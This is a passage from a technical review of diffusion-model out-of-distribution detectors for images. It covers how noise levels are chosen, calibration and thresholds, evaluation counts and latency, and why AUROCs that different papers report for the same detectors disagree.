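
### What each noise level reveals

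A little noise hides only the finest detail, so the network's response depends mostly on texture, sharpness and traces of compression or resizing. More noise hides these and leaves the larger shapes. A great deal of noise leaves little except overall colour and brightness.

Timesteps are a poor way to compare noise levels between papers, because the same timestep corresponds to different noise levels on different schedules. With DDPM's usual linear schedule, timesteps 100, 300, 500 and 700 correspond to σ ≈ 0.34, 1.2, 3.4 and 12. On the schedule that Graham and colleagues describe, timestep 100 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.52.

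The Gaussian example shows how quickly the signal weakens. For a single noise draw, the squared length of the noised image separates the faded OOD images from the ID images by

37.6 / (1 + σ²)

The gap between the mean ID and OOD scores is 18.8 ID standard deviations at σ = 1, 3.8 at σ = 3 and 0.37 at σ = 10, where the AUROC is about 0.60 even with the right sign. The clean images differ by the same amount at every noise level, but at high σ random variation in the noise hides the difference. Averaging over several noise draws recovers some of the gap but requires more network evaluations.

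Reconstruction error is a partial exception, because the detector compares the restored image with the clean input. Graham and colleagues noticed that restorations from above timestep 700 look like new samples, and suggested that they add little. But leaving out the high noise levels lowered the AUROC on most of their 15 pairs, sometimes by a lot:

| ID vs OOD | Timesteps up to 1,000 | Up to 600 | Up to 200 |
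|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.685 | 0.563 | 0.456 |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.697 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| SVHN vs its top-to-bottom flips | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

Suppose the restored image is a random ID image, unrelated to the input x. Its average squared distance from x is ‖x − m‖² plus the total variance of the ID data, where m is the average ID image. The variance is the same for every input, so differences in this error depend only on how far each input is from the average ID image. That distance can help separate two datasets, but randomly chosen ID images would work just as well without a diffusion model.

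### How much the choice matters

SCOPED, the detector based on the ratio of score to curvature, scores 0.814 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with its default timesteps, 1 and 300. With the best single timestep for that pair, it scores 0.964. Barkley and colleagues also list its AUROC at each timestep separately. With CIFAR-10 as ID data:

| Timestep | vs SVHN | vs CelebA | vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.885 | 0.768 |
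| 100 | 0.912 | 0.365 | 0.545 |
| 200 | 0.964 | 0.280 | 0.756 |
| 300 | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.460 |
| 500 | 0.859 | 0.651 | 0.485 |

The best timestep for SVHN is the worst one for CelebA. Any rule that uses only ID data chooses the same timestep for all three OOD datasets, so it can't get the best result on every one. Choosing the best timestep for each of the three pairs gives an average of 0.872, compared with 0.773 for the best common timestep (1) and 0.741 for the default combination.

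Barkley and colleagues call the two-timestep version robust because its average score over nine pairs stays between 0.776 and 0.897 for the 25 combinations they tried. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA alone, however, the same combinations score between 0.285 and 0.940.

Using more noise levels can make detection worse. EigenScore, which sums the leading eigenvalues of the posterior covariance, drops from 0.778 to 0.627 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with ten noise levels instead of five. Its average over twelve pairs also falls, from 0.834 to 0.808, although Shoushtari and colleagues write that denser schedules bring marginal improvements. One pair, CIFAR-100 vs CelebA, improves considerably, from 0.448 to 0.589.

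EigenScore weights all noise levels equally, so even an uninformative level adds random variation to the total. If the five extra levels were uninformative and all values were normally distributed, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN would fall to about 0.71 with independent levels or 0.65 with perfectly correlated ones. The measured AUROC is lower, at 0.627, so some of the extra levels probably rank the two datasets in the wrong order.

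Reconstruction error at a single noise level has the same problem. In Graham and colleagues' tests with squared error, moving from timestep 250 to 500 raised the AUROC from 0.378 to 0.510 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but lowered it from 0.904 to 0.748 on the reverse pair.

### Choosing levels from ID data alone

Barkley and colleagues choose SCOPED's timesteps for images by how much of the image survives the noise. At each timestep, they compute

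clean energy / (clean energy + noise energy),

averaged over CIFAR-10, where the energy is the sum of squared values. They take timestep 1 to keep the fine detail, and timestep 300 because about 95 per cent of the signal remains there and the curve begins a steady decline. The 95 per cent seems too high. With DDPM's usual linear schedule and pixel values between −1 and 1, this fraction can't exceed 62 per cent at timestep 300.

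Whatever its correct value, the fraction depends only on the images and the noise schedule, so it contains no information about how the network responds. It would be similar for most collections of photographs.

One approach for simulated robots uses the single noise level that was most probable in training. Which level this is depends on whether probability density is measured over σ or log σ. If log σ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the density over σ peaks at σ = exp(μ − s²), while the density over log σ peaks at σ = exp(μ).

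DUO instead chooses timesteps by how stable their values are. For each candidate timestep, Javid and colleagues compute the coefficient of variation of the sensitivity over ID images, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute mean. They keep the timesteps with the smallest coefficients and give the most stable ones the most weight. This is reasonable because a shift of a given relative size is easier to detect when ID values vary little, but the rule doesn't estimate the shift itself. At very high noise all images look alike, so the values can be very stable but useless for detection. The candidates therefore include only low and middle noise levels.

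In the Gaussian example, the coefficient of variation of the squared noise prediction is √(2/3,072), or about 0.026, at every noise level. The stability rule would therefore give no basis for choosing σ = 1, where the detector works perfectly, over σ = 10, where it barely works.

Repeatability is a better measure in this example. The builder scores each ID image with several noise draws and computes what share of the variance comes from differences between images. The share is 1/(1 + σ²)², which is 0.25 at σ = 1, 0.01 at σ = 3 and 0.0001 at σ = 10. CFS, the detector that uses internal activations, chooses its network blocks with a similar comparison. Repeatability can also mislead, since the scores at a noise level can be very consistent but reflect something irrelevant, such as the way a camera compresses its images.

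Choi and colleagues chose the noise levels for Projection Regret using rotated copies of ID images. Such copies offer some evidence about the shift, but the levels that detect rotation may not detect a new kind of object, so it makes sense to try several alterations and keep a range of levels.

### What tuning on OOD data adds

Tuning a detector on the same OOD dataset used to test it inflates its results, because the settings then reflect the test data. SCOPED averages 0.884 over nine pairs with its best fixed timestep. Choosing the best of ten timesteps separately for each pair raises the average to 0.944. Barkley and colleagues rightly call this second figure an unattainable upper bound.

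The settings behind EigenScore's tuned average of 0.869 varied widely between dataset pairs. CIFAR-10 vs SVHN used a single timestep, 150, while SVHN vs CIFAR-100 used ten, from 100 to 550. Shoushtari and colleagues tuned and tested on separate images, which prevents overfitting to individual images. But both sets came from the same OOD dataset, so the gain still depends on knowing that dataset in advance.

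The gain grows with the number of settings tried. If ten settings have AUROCs that scatter around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best one will be about 0.08 above that average. A detector with many adjustable settings therefore gains more from tuning than a simple one, which distorts comparisons between them. Tuning on some foreign datasets and reporting results only on others avoids the problem.

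### Combining the values into one number

Calibration turns the raw values into a measure of how unusual an input is. The simplest method is to average Z-scores, as DDPM-OOD does with its 200 reconstruction errors.

Graham and colleagues also tested two joint models in place of the Z-scores. A Gaussian mixture describes the ID values as a sum of several Gaussian clouds, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around them. Each had a mean AUROC of 0.756 over the 15 pairs, compared with 0.795 for the Z-scores. The largest difference was on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, with 0.685 for the Z-scores, 0.558 for the mixture and 0.568 for the SVM.

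Overfitting is a plausible explanation, because even one Gaussian with a full covariance matrix has 20,300 parameters in 200 dimensions, while the Z-scores need only 400.

The standard deviation of an average of Z-scores depends on how correlated the scores are. For 200 scores, it is 0.07 if they are independent and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The builder therefore has to standardise the average again, as DUO does, so that a cutoff such as 2 means two standard deviations.

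Kernel density estimation suits detectors with a single value per noise level. It places a small Gaussian bump on each ID value and adds up the bumps. A low total at a new value suggests that the input is out-of-distribution.

SCOPED keeps the larger of an image's negative log densities at two timesteps. This is risky because a density depends on the scale of the values. If the ID values at one timestep are spread ten times as widely as those at the other, with the same shape, their negative log densities are higher by log 10, or about 2.3, for every image. The larger value will then usually come from that timestep, whether or not it is informative. Replacing each negative log density with its rank among the ID images at the same timestep removes the difference in scale.

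When each image is summarised by only a few values, the choice of calibration method may not matter much. Li and colleagues tried three methods on six statistics like DiffPath's, using the same model and four pairs of datasets. The average AUROC was 0.839 for a Gaussian mixture, 0.837 for the distance to the nearest neighbours, and 0.845 for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance from the ID mean in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between the statistics.

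Their method reached 0.869, and they conclude that geometric methods beat density-based ones. But their method also used two statistics instead of six, so the gain may come from the statistics. The two categories also overlap, since ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by density under a single Gaussian.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test, which flags values that are too low as well as too high, is necessary whenever OOD inputs could move the statistic either way. They can do so for the likelihood, the squared reconstruction error, the length of the noise prediction, and any statistic from a fixed model trained on other data. In Shoushtari and colleagues' plots with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, noise predictions are shorter for house numbers than for ID images, while the lengths for CIFAR-100 largely overlap with the ID values.

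Averaging Z-scores across noise levels can hide an OOD input, because positive and negative scores cancel. An input with a Z-score of +2 at one level and −2 at another has an average of zero, so it looks normal. Averaging the squared Z-scores instead gives 4, compared with 1 for a typical ID input.

Two-sided tests can also rank OOD inputs as more typical than ID inputs. Suppose the ID values follow N(0, 1) and the OOD values cluster more tightly around zero, following N(0, 0.25²). A test that flags values far from zero then has an AUROC of 0.16. This could be why SCOPED has an AUROC as low as 0.280 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA at timestep 200, although it fits a density to the ID values.

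The threshold has to be calculated from the same statistic that the test uses. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) combines the score from a diffusion model with the gradients of a classifier, and flags an input if the absolute value of the result exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the signed values on held-out ID data. If those values are symmetric around zero, the false-alarm rate is 2α, or 10 per cent when the target is 5 per cent. Taking the quantile of the absolute values instead fixes this.

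### A reference set of about 100 images

For UFCOD's reference set, Li and colleagues use 150 ID images for CIFAR-10, 100 for SVHN and 80 for CelebA. They choose these images by facility location, trying to minimize the average distance from an ID image to its nearest reference.

A small reference set can be enough because UFCOD computes only two numbers per image. Li and colleagues estimate that covering a region of radius 10 at a spacing of 1 takes about 20² = 400 points, and that fewer are enough in practice. With six numbers per image, the same estimate would give 20⁶, or 64 million points.

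Selecting references by facility location works only slightly better than selecting them at random. Averaged over tests with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as ID data, the AUROC was 0.878 with facility location and 0.868 with random references. K-center greedy, which spreads the references as widely as possible, was much worse on SVHN, with 0.804 against 0.953, because it tends to choose outliers.

Facility location also needs a larger pool of ID images to choose from, and the network has to process all of them. Someone who has only 100 images should expect the result for randomly chosen references.

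Performance rises quickly between 10 and 100 references and then levels off. With 100 references, Li and colleagues report 97 per cent of the performance they get with the full ID dataset. If this percentage refers to average AUROC, which is 0.937 with 100 references, the full dataset would give about 0.966. Chance is 0.5, so using 100 references instead of the full dataset would lose about 6 per cent of the detector's advantage over chance.

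As its last step, UFCOD standardises its distances using the mean and standard deviation over the reference set, so that one cutoff can serve for every task. The mean and standard deviation should exclude each reference image's distance to itself, which is always zero. Even after standardisation, the ID values had a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.86 for CIFAR-10, but −0.12 and 1.06 for SVHN. If these values were normally distributed, a shared cutoff of 2 would cause false alarms on 1.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 2.3 per cent of SVHN images.

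### Setting the threshold

It is safer to set the threshold on ID images held out from both fitting the density and choosing the references. Images used for fitting get scores that are too normal. In a kernel density estimate, for example, each one raises the estimated density at its own location. A threshold based on them would be too low and cause too many false alarms.

For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the values of n held-out images are sorted from least to most suspicious. With 100 images and a target of 5 per cent, this is the 96th value. The false-alarm rate then averages just under 5 per cent, but it varies between sets of 100 images with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 2,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.5 points. A target of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 images. One hundred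 images may be enough to rank inputs well but are too few to set a precise threshold.

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is high. DiffPath-6D has an average AUROC of 0.931. If a detector with that AUROC has normally distributed ID and OOD values with equal variance, the two means are 2.10 standard deviations apart. A threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the ID mean then gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and detects 67 per cent of OOD inputs.

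Now suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are out-of-distribution. The detector catches 67 of them and also raises 495 false alarms among the 9,900 ID inputs, so only 12 per cent of its alarms are correct. Raising the threshold makes the alarms more reliable but misses more OOD inputs:

| False-alarm rate | OOD inputs caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 12% |
| 1% | 41% | 29% |
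| 0.1% | 16% | 62% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.99, fewer than half of the alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This may be acceptable if each alarm sends an image to a radiologist, but probably not if each alarm stops a production line.

A two-sided test divides its false alarms between the two ends. With 2.5 per cent at each end, the same detector catches 55 per cent of OOD inputs, compared with 67 per cent for a one-sided test, but it can also detect a shift in the unexpected direction.

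The AUROC determines these figures only if the values are assumed to be normally distributed. A detector that separates 86 per cent of OOD inputs perfectly from ID inputs, and gives the rest values distributed like those of ID inputs, also has an AUROC of 0.931, but it catches 87 per cent of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Anyone comparing detectors for practical use should therefore ask for the detection rate at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate.

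### Checking the calibration

The basic calibration check is to compute, for each of a further set of ID images, the share of calibration images with a more suspicious value. If the calibration is good, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But a correct false-alarm rate is not evidence that the detector can recognize OOD images, because a detector that assigns random scores can achieve it too.

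| What to measure | Sign of a fault | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on 1,000 fresh ID images, with a target of 5% | Fewer than about 36 or more than about 64 | The threshold came from images used for fitting, or from too few images |
| Alarms for each class, camera or hospital | One group causes most of the false alarms | The calibration set contains too few images of that group |
| The same image with new noise draws | The decision often changes | The noise level is too high, or the detector averages too few draws |
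| Share of alarms from each noise level | One level causes nearly all of them | The values from different levels are not on the same scale |
| Estimated densities of unusual inputs | Many are exactly zero | The computer rounds tiny densities to zero, so the detector can't rank these inputs |
| Alarm rate over time | It rises or falls steadily | The inputs have changed, or someone has altered the image processing |

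## What each detector costs to run

The basic unit of computation is the function evaluation, which is one pass of one image through the diffusion network. The detectors covered so far use between one and several thousand evaluations per input. Running time also depends on how many passes a graphics processor (GPU) can handle at once, so a detector that uses more evaluations can still be faster.

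### Counting the evaluations

DDPM-OOD restores each image from 100 noise levels, and a restoration from a higher level takes more steps. With one step per timestep, the restorations would take 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000 steps, or 50,500 evaluations in total. Graham and colleagues use a faster sampler that covers ten timesteps per step, which reduces the total to

1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050.

The restorations from high noise levels account for most of the evaluations. Using only noise levels up to timestep 600 would take 1,830 evaluations, and using only those up to timestep 200 would take 210.

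LMD fills in the blanked squares ten times, using 1,000 denoising steps each time, for a total of 10,000 model evaluations. At 256 × 256 pixels, Liu and colleagues filled them in only once, which takes 1,000 evaluations.

In EigenScore, each round of subspace iteration calls the denoiser twice per direction, or six times for three directions. Shoushtari and colleagues repeat the rounds for every noise draw and noise level. Javid and colleagues put the total at 7,000 calls, which is about 1,170 rounds at six calls each. With five noise levels, that would be about 230 rounds per level, for example 23 noise draws with ten rounds each.

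DUO's 32 directions need two calls each at three noise levels, and the reconstruction error needs one call at each of five levels:

32 × 2 × 3 + 5 = 197.

GEPC's 16 evaluations are consistent with eight calls at each of two noise levels, one for the noised image and one for each of seven transformations. *GEPC* counts the identity as one of the seven, and leaving it out would reduce the total to 14.

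DiffPath's ten steps take ten evaluations. By default, SCOPED uses two forward passes and two Jacobian–vector products, equivalent to about four evaluations. Barkley and colleagues describe this as an order of magnitude fewer than comparable methods need. Compared with DiffPath, that description fits the single-level version of SCOPED if only its one forward pass is counted. The default version needs about 40% as many evaluations as DiffPath when the Jacobian–vector products are included.

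### Getting by with fewer evaluations

DDPM-OOD can skip most of its restorations with little loss of accuracy. If it uses every fourth starting point, the restorations take 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 97 steps, for a total of 1,225 evaluations. In Graham and colleagues' tests, this lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.58 points on a 100-point scale across the 15 pairs. Using every eighth starting point reduced the work to 13 restorations and 637 evaluations, and lowered the AUROC by 1.49 points. This version still beat the strongest competing method on 13 of the 15 pairs, but performance fell substantially with fewer than 13 restorations.

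When compute was limited, dropping the highest noise levels worked better than thinning out all levels equally. This may not hold for larger images, which need more noise to hide the same features.

Later papers list only 350 evaluations for DDPM-OOD, a reduced setting that Heng and colleagues used when they reran the detector. They may have used something close to every sixteenth starting point, which would give seven restorations and 343 evaluations. That would be well below the 13 restorations at which Graham and colleagues' results began to suffer, so the running time at 350 evaluations shouldn't be paired with the original detector's accuracy.

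Three other detectors also keep most of their accuracy with fewer evaluations. The averages below come from different sets of dataset pairs, so they are comparable only within each detector:

| Detector | Setting | Evaluations | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath-6D | 5 steps | 5 | 0.929 |
| | 10 steps (default) | 10 | 0.931 |
| | 25 steps | 25 | 0.919 |
| | 50 steps | 50 | 0.910 |
| SCOPED | 1 noise level | about 2 | 0.884 |
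| | 2 noise levels (default) | about 4 | 0.892 |
| DUO | 1 noise level for sensitivity | 69 | 0.890 |
| | 24 directions | 149 | 0.892 |
| | 32 directions, 3 levels (default) | 197 | 0.897 |
| | 48 directions | 293 | 0.901 |
| | 3 noise draws | 581 | 0.898 |

DiffPath does about as well with five steps as with ten, and with five it needs hardly more compute than SCOPED. For DUO, measuring the sensitivity at one noise level instead of three saves about two thirds of the evaluations and lowers the average by 0.007. Tripling the number of noise draws nearly triples the compute and raises the average by 0.001.

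EigenScore would probably work just as well with one eigenvalue instead of three, which would cut the evaluations to about 2,300 if the number of rounds stayed the same.

### Latency for a single image

Javid and colleagues measured how long six detectors take to process one image on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The last column shows this latency divided by the number of evaluations.

| Detector | Evaluations | Latency | Time per evaluation |
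|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 s | 19 ms |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 s | 1.4 ms |
| DDPM-OOD (reduced) | 350 | 3.62 s | 10 ms |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 s | 29 ms |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 s | 1.4 ms |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 s | 9 ms |
| SCOPED | 2 forward passes and 2 Jacobian–vector products | – | – |

DUO is as fast as DiffPath despite using about twenty times as many evaluations. EigenScore uses twenty times as many evaluations as the reduced DDPM-OOD but takes less than three times as long. Differences in code and network design may explain part of this, since Javid and colleagues ran the official implementations where these existed. The order in which the evaluations have to run probably explains most of it.

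#### Sequential and parallel evaluations

Processing a single 32 × 32 pixel image leaves most of a large GPU idle. The GPU must still run the network's layers in order, so a pass with one image takes nearly as long as a pass with several.

DiffPath's steps have to run in sequence, so the GPU makes ten separate passes, mostly at low load. DUO's perturbed copies are independent, so the GPU can process many of them in the same pass.

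This advantage disappears when there are enough images to keep the GPU busy. Heng and colleagues report that one DiffPath step takes 0.25 seconds for a batch of 256 images on an A5000, a less powerful GPU. That is only about nine times as long as a step for one image took on the A100. All ten steps take 2.5 seconds, or about 0.01 seconds per image. If DUO's evaluations ran at the same speed, it would need 49 seconds for the batch. DUO gains little from larger batches because the copies of a single image already keep the GPU busy.

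The other detectors fall between these extremes:

- LMD's ten attempts are independent, but each is a chain of 1,000 steps. The measured latency suggests that the attempts ran one after another. Running them side by side could reduce it from 191 seconds to about 19.
- DDPM-OOD's restorations are also independent, and the longest chain has 100 steps. At 10 milliseconds per step, the full version would take about 52 seconds in sequence, but only about one second if the GPU could run all the restorations at once.
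- In EigenScore, the rounds have to run in order, while the directions, noise draws and noise levels can run in parallel.
- GEPC's and SCOPED's evaluations are all independent. GEPC's 0.15 seconds may therefore come from code that makes some of the calls one at a time. Barkley and colleagues argue that SCOPED is much faster than DiffPath for this reason, but they don't report a measured latency.

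### Image size and memory

A pass through the network takes longer for larger images. In Heng and colleagues' measurements, a DiffPath step on 256 images took 0.25 seconds at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.94 seconds at 64 × 64. That is 3.8 times as long for four times as many pixels, although the two sizes used different networks.

If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of pixels, one evaluation at 256 × 256 would take about 0.06 seconds on a fully used A5000. DiffPath would then need about 0.6 seconds per image, LMD with a single attempt about one minute, and DDPM-OOD with all its restorations about five minutes. These estimates are rough because networks for large images are usually designed differently.

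Memory limits how many evaluations can run in parallel. DUO's 192 perturbed copies contain 64 times as many pixels at 256 × 256 as at 32 × 32, and the network's activations grow roughly in proportion. With the eight directions that Javid and colleagues used for larger images, DUO needs only 53 evaluations. Processing the copies in smaller groups also reduces memory use but increases latency.

DUO could save further time and memory by stopping each perturbed pass at the decoder layer where it measures sensitivity. The sensitivity doesn't depend on later layers, which often work at the full image size. The five passes for the reconstruction error would still need to run to the end.

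SCOPED can compute its Jacobian–vector products without the extra memory of a backward pass if the program computes the derivatives alongside the activations in the forward pass. Detectors that use LPIPS must keep a second network in memory, though comparing two small images with it takes little compute relative to a full restoration.

### The cost of calibration

The builder pays for calibration once, but has to pay again after changing the diffusion model, the settings or the definition of normal data.

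DiffPath's published procedure uses the whole ID training set. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this takes 500,000 evaluations, or about eight minutes at the A5000 speed. SCOPED would need the equivalent of about 200,000 evaluations. UFCOD, which compares new images with a small reference set, needs about 1,000 evaluations for 100 randomly chosen references.

DUO calibrates on just 500 images, but it also has to choose a layer. For this it measures the sensitivity of each image and four altered copies at five candidate noise levels:

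500 × 5 × 5 × 64 = 800,000 evaluations.

The reconstruction errors add another 12,500. DUO uses a hundredth as many images as DiffPath, but its total is higher and would take about 13 minutes at the same speed. This assumes the program records all candidate layers in the same pass. Running the network again for each layer would multiply the total.

The number of calibration images affects EigenScore's running time much more. At 7,000 evaluations per image, 500 images would take about an hour, and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about four days. LMD can rank images without calibration because it uses the median distance directly as its score. It still needs ID images to set a threshold, and 100 of them would take one million evaluations.

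### Choosing a detector by time budget

A video camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. DiffPath takes about that long for a single step, so even five steps are too slow. The best candidates are CFS, which uses internal activations from a single pass, and SCOPED, whose evaluations can run in parallel. Both would need testing on the actual hardware. Graham and colleagues consider DDPM-OOD unsuitable for self-driving cars.

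GEPC, DiffPath and DUO are all fast enough if images arrive one at a time and each answer can take about 0.3 seconds. DUO had the best average AUROC of the three in Javid and colleagues' comparison, but it needs a diffusion model trained on the ID data. DiffPath is the simpler choice if only a general model is available.

For a large archive, the total number of evaluations matters more than latency. At the A5000 speed for small images, one million images would take DiffPath just under three hours, DUO a little over two days, EigenScore 79 days and LMD 113 days. Running two detectors in sequence could reduce the number of evaluations. Running DiffPath on every image and DUO on only the most suspicious tenth would average about 30 evaluations per image, but DUO would not be run on OOD inputs that DiffPath had ranked as normal.

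A hospital may be able to wait seconds or even minutes for a warning about a scan. DDPM-OOD with 13 to 25 restorations is practical there, and the full version may be too. EigenScore is also fast enough, but DUO, which also needs an ID model, runs 34 times as fast and has a higher average AUROC. LMD's running time is the hardest to justify, at more than three minutes for one small image unless its attempts run in parallel.

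## How far the reported results can be trusted across dataset pairs

Many published AUROCs are not comparable, so choosing a detector by its compute and published accuracy can be misleading. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, four groups have published AUROCs ranging from 0.085 to 0.979 for DDPM-OOD, the detector that restores an image from up to a hundred noise levels.

### Four results for the same detector

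Graham and colleagues, who invented DDPM-OOD, report 0.979. Among the groups that reran it, Heng and colleagues got 0.390, Shoushtari and colleagues 0.944, and Li and colleagues 0.085. Five other dataset pairs appear in all four papers and help narrow down the causes of these differences. The last column uses Li and colleagues' results for models trained on the in-distribution data.

| ID vs OOD | Original | Original, squared error only | DiffPath paper | EigenScore paper | UFCOD paper |
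|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.979 | 0.402 | 0.390 | 0.944 | 0.085 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 1.000 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.992 | 0.229 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.685 | 0.703 | 0.659 | 0.642 | 0.539 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.863 | 0.795 | 0.922 | 0.815 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.951 | 0.963 | 0.983 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

The reported results are all good when SVHN is the in-distribution (ID) data. The large disagreements are on the two pairs where SVHN is the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. On those pairs, squared error is misleading, and the detector depends on its other distance, LPIPS.

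Shoushtari and colleagues used diffusion models of a different design, but their results are within 0.07 of the original results on all six dataset pairs. This is a fairly good replication, so the original 0.979 is probably sound.

Heng and colleagues cut the number of network evaluations from 5,050 to 350 when they reran DDPM-OOD, but this can't explain their AUROC of 0.390, because Graham and colleagues still got 0.966 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.999 on CelebA vs SVHN with 343 evaluations. The rerun looks more like the version that uses only squared error. Its AUROCs differ from that version's by 0.05 on average, and from the full detector's by 0.20. Perhaps Heng and colleagues left out LPIPS, the perceptual distance, but this is a guess. They describe DDPM-OOD as a test of perceptual quality, so the omission would have been an accident.

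The 0.085 is harder to explain. A reversed sign is an unlikely cause, because flipping it would turn 0.085 into 0.915 but would also turn the good result on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 into 0.017. The training data aren't the reason either, since the model was trained on CIFAR-10, as it should be for this pair. Squared error may again be the cause. Javid and colleagues got 0.148 on this pair from the squared error of a single denoising step, and the inpainting detector LMD scored 0.155 when its inventors replaced LPIPS with squared error. None of the three groups that reran DDPM-OOD comments on the difference from the original.

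#### Other problems in the UFCOD comparison

Li and colleagues also list 0.046 for LMD on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Heng and colleagues got 0.992, as did LMD's inventors, and Shoushtari and colleagues got 0.821. Li and colleagues describe LMD as a measure of likelihood, but it works by blanking out parts of the image and filling them in. In their main table, LMD's results are within 0.1 of plain likelihood's on all twelve pairs. Li and colleagues may have run something close to a likelihood test under LMD's name.

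Their main table also puts most of the competing detectors at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues write that they trained each baseline on the full ID training set, but the table uses baseline models trained on CIFAR-10 even where the ID data are faces or house numbers. A one-sided statistic from a fixed model can't do well on both orders of a dataset pair, and DDPM-OOD accordingly averages 0.502 on the six pairs that appear in both orders. The appendix has results for models trained on SVHN and CelebA. Using the model trained on each pair's ID dataset raises DDPM-OOD's average over the twelve pairs from 0.532 to 0.639 and LMD's from 0.594 to 0.653.

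The text and tables disagree about UFCOD itself on four pairs:

| ID vs OOD | Table | Text |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.951 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.774 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.883 | 0.954 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.904 |

Li and colleagues write that UFCOD beats DiffPath's 0.923 on Textures, but the figure in their table is lower than that. They also say UFCOD is the best detector on seven pairs, but in the table it is best on five and tied on one. For CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the lower figure is more credible because they use it again in their failure analysis and got 0.558 in a separate experiment.

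### Other reruns, and figures copied between papers

Heng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.979 on SVHN vs CelebA for DiffPath-6D, which summarises noise predictions along a path in six numbers, while Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.328. An AUROC of 0.328 means that the detector usually scored faces as more normal than house numbers. Both groups list a CelebA model. Their results differ by at most 0.04 on seven of the nine pairs they share. The other exception is CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, where Heng and colleagues report 0.910 and Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.729.

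The number of steps is unlikely to be the cause, because Heng and colleagues got between 0.940 and 0.997 on SVHN vs CelebA with anywhere from 5 to 50 steps. The density estimate is a more likely cause, though this too is a guess. They tried several cluster counts and covariance types for the Gaussian mixture, but don't say how they chose among them. A different mixture, or a different CelebA model, might put faces in the middle of the normal range.

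Javid and colleagues' rerun of DiffPathV2 scored 0.535 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where the detector's inventors had reported 0.994. The 0.994 already looked suspicious because the same detector scored 0.001 with another base model. The rerun's score is close to the 0.527 that the inventors got before they weighted the errors by structural similarity. On CelebA vs CIFAR-100, the rerun's 0.995 is also close to the unweighted 0.999 and far from the weighted 0.798. Either the rerun left out the weighting, or the weighting had large effects only in the original experiment. In both cases, 0.994 shouldn't count as evidence that the detector can separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

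GEPC, which flips the image and compares the network's outputs, averages 0.856 over nine dataset pairs in the same comparison, compared with 0.908 in its own paper.

Reported scores for older baselines also vary between papers. Density of states, which fits a density to several statistics of a Glow model, scores 0.964 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in Graham et al., 0.955 in Heng et al., 0.752 in Shoushtari et al. and 0.040 in Li et al.

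Two papers that report the same figure don't necessarily confirm each other, because both may be repeating a single measurement. Javid and colleagues' results for DDPM-OOD, LMD and DiffPath are identical to Shoushtari and colleagues' to three decimals on all twelve dataset pairs. Li and colleagues' row for DiffPath is identical to the original one. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), by SCOPED's inventors Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, also contains the disputed 0.390 for DDPM-OOD.

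### Detecting the resizing instead of the content

A diffusion model with a fixed input size requires images to be resized, which can leave traces that are much easier to detect than a change of content. For example, enlarging an image by linear interpolation inserts the average, (a + b)/2, between neighbouring pixel values a and b in a row. This halves the step from one pixel to the next, so the image has less fine detail regardless of what it shows. Shrinking a larger image does not have this effect.

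With Heng and colleagues' ImageNet model, unequal blur between the two datasets raised DiffPath-6D's AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA from 0.502 to 0.999. Seven of their twelve dataset pairs had unequal blur, and the AUROC was at least 0.998 on all seven. With equal blur, the same seven pairs average 0.844. Nearly perfect results across unrelated datasets are therefore a reason to check how the images were processed.

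#### TinyImageNet

The same fault may explain DiffPath's oddly high scores against TinyImageNet, 0.993 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 0.995 with CIFAR-100. In this test, Shoushtari and colleagues resized all images to 32 × 32, which shrank TinyImageNet's 64 × 64 photographs and left CIFAR unchanged.

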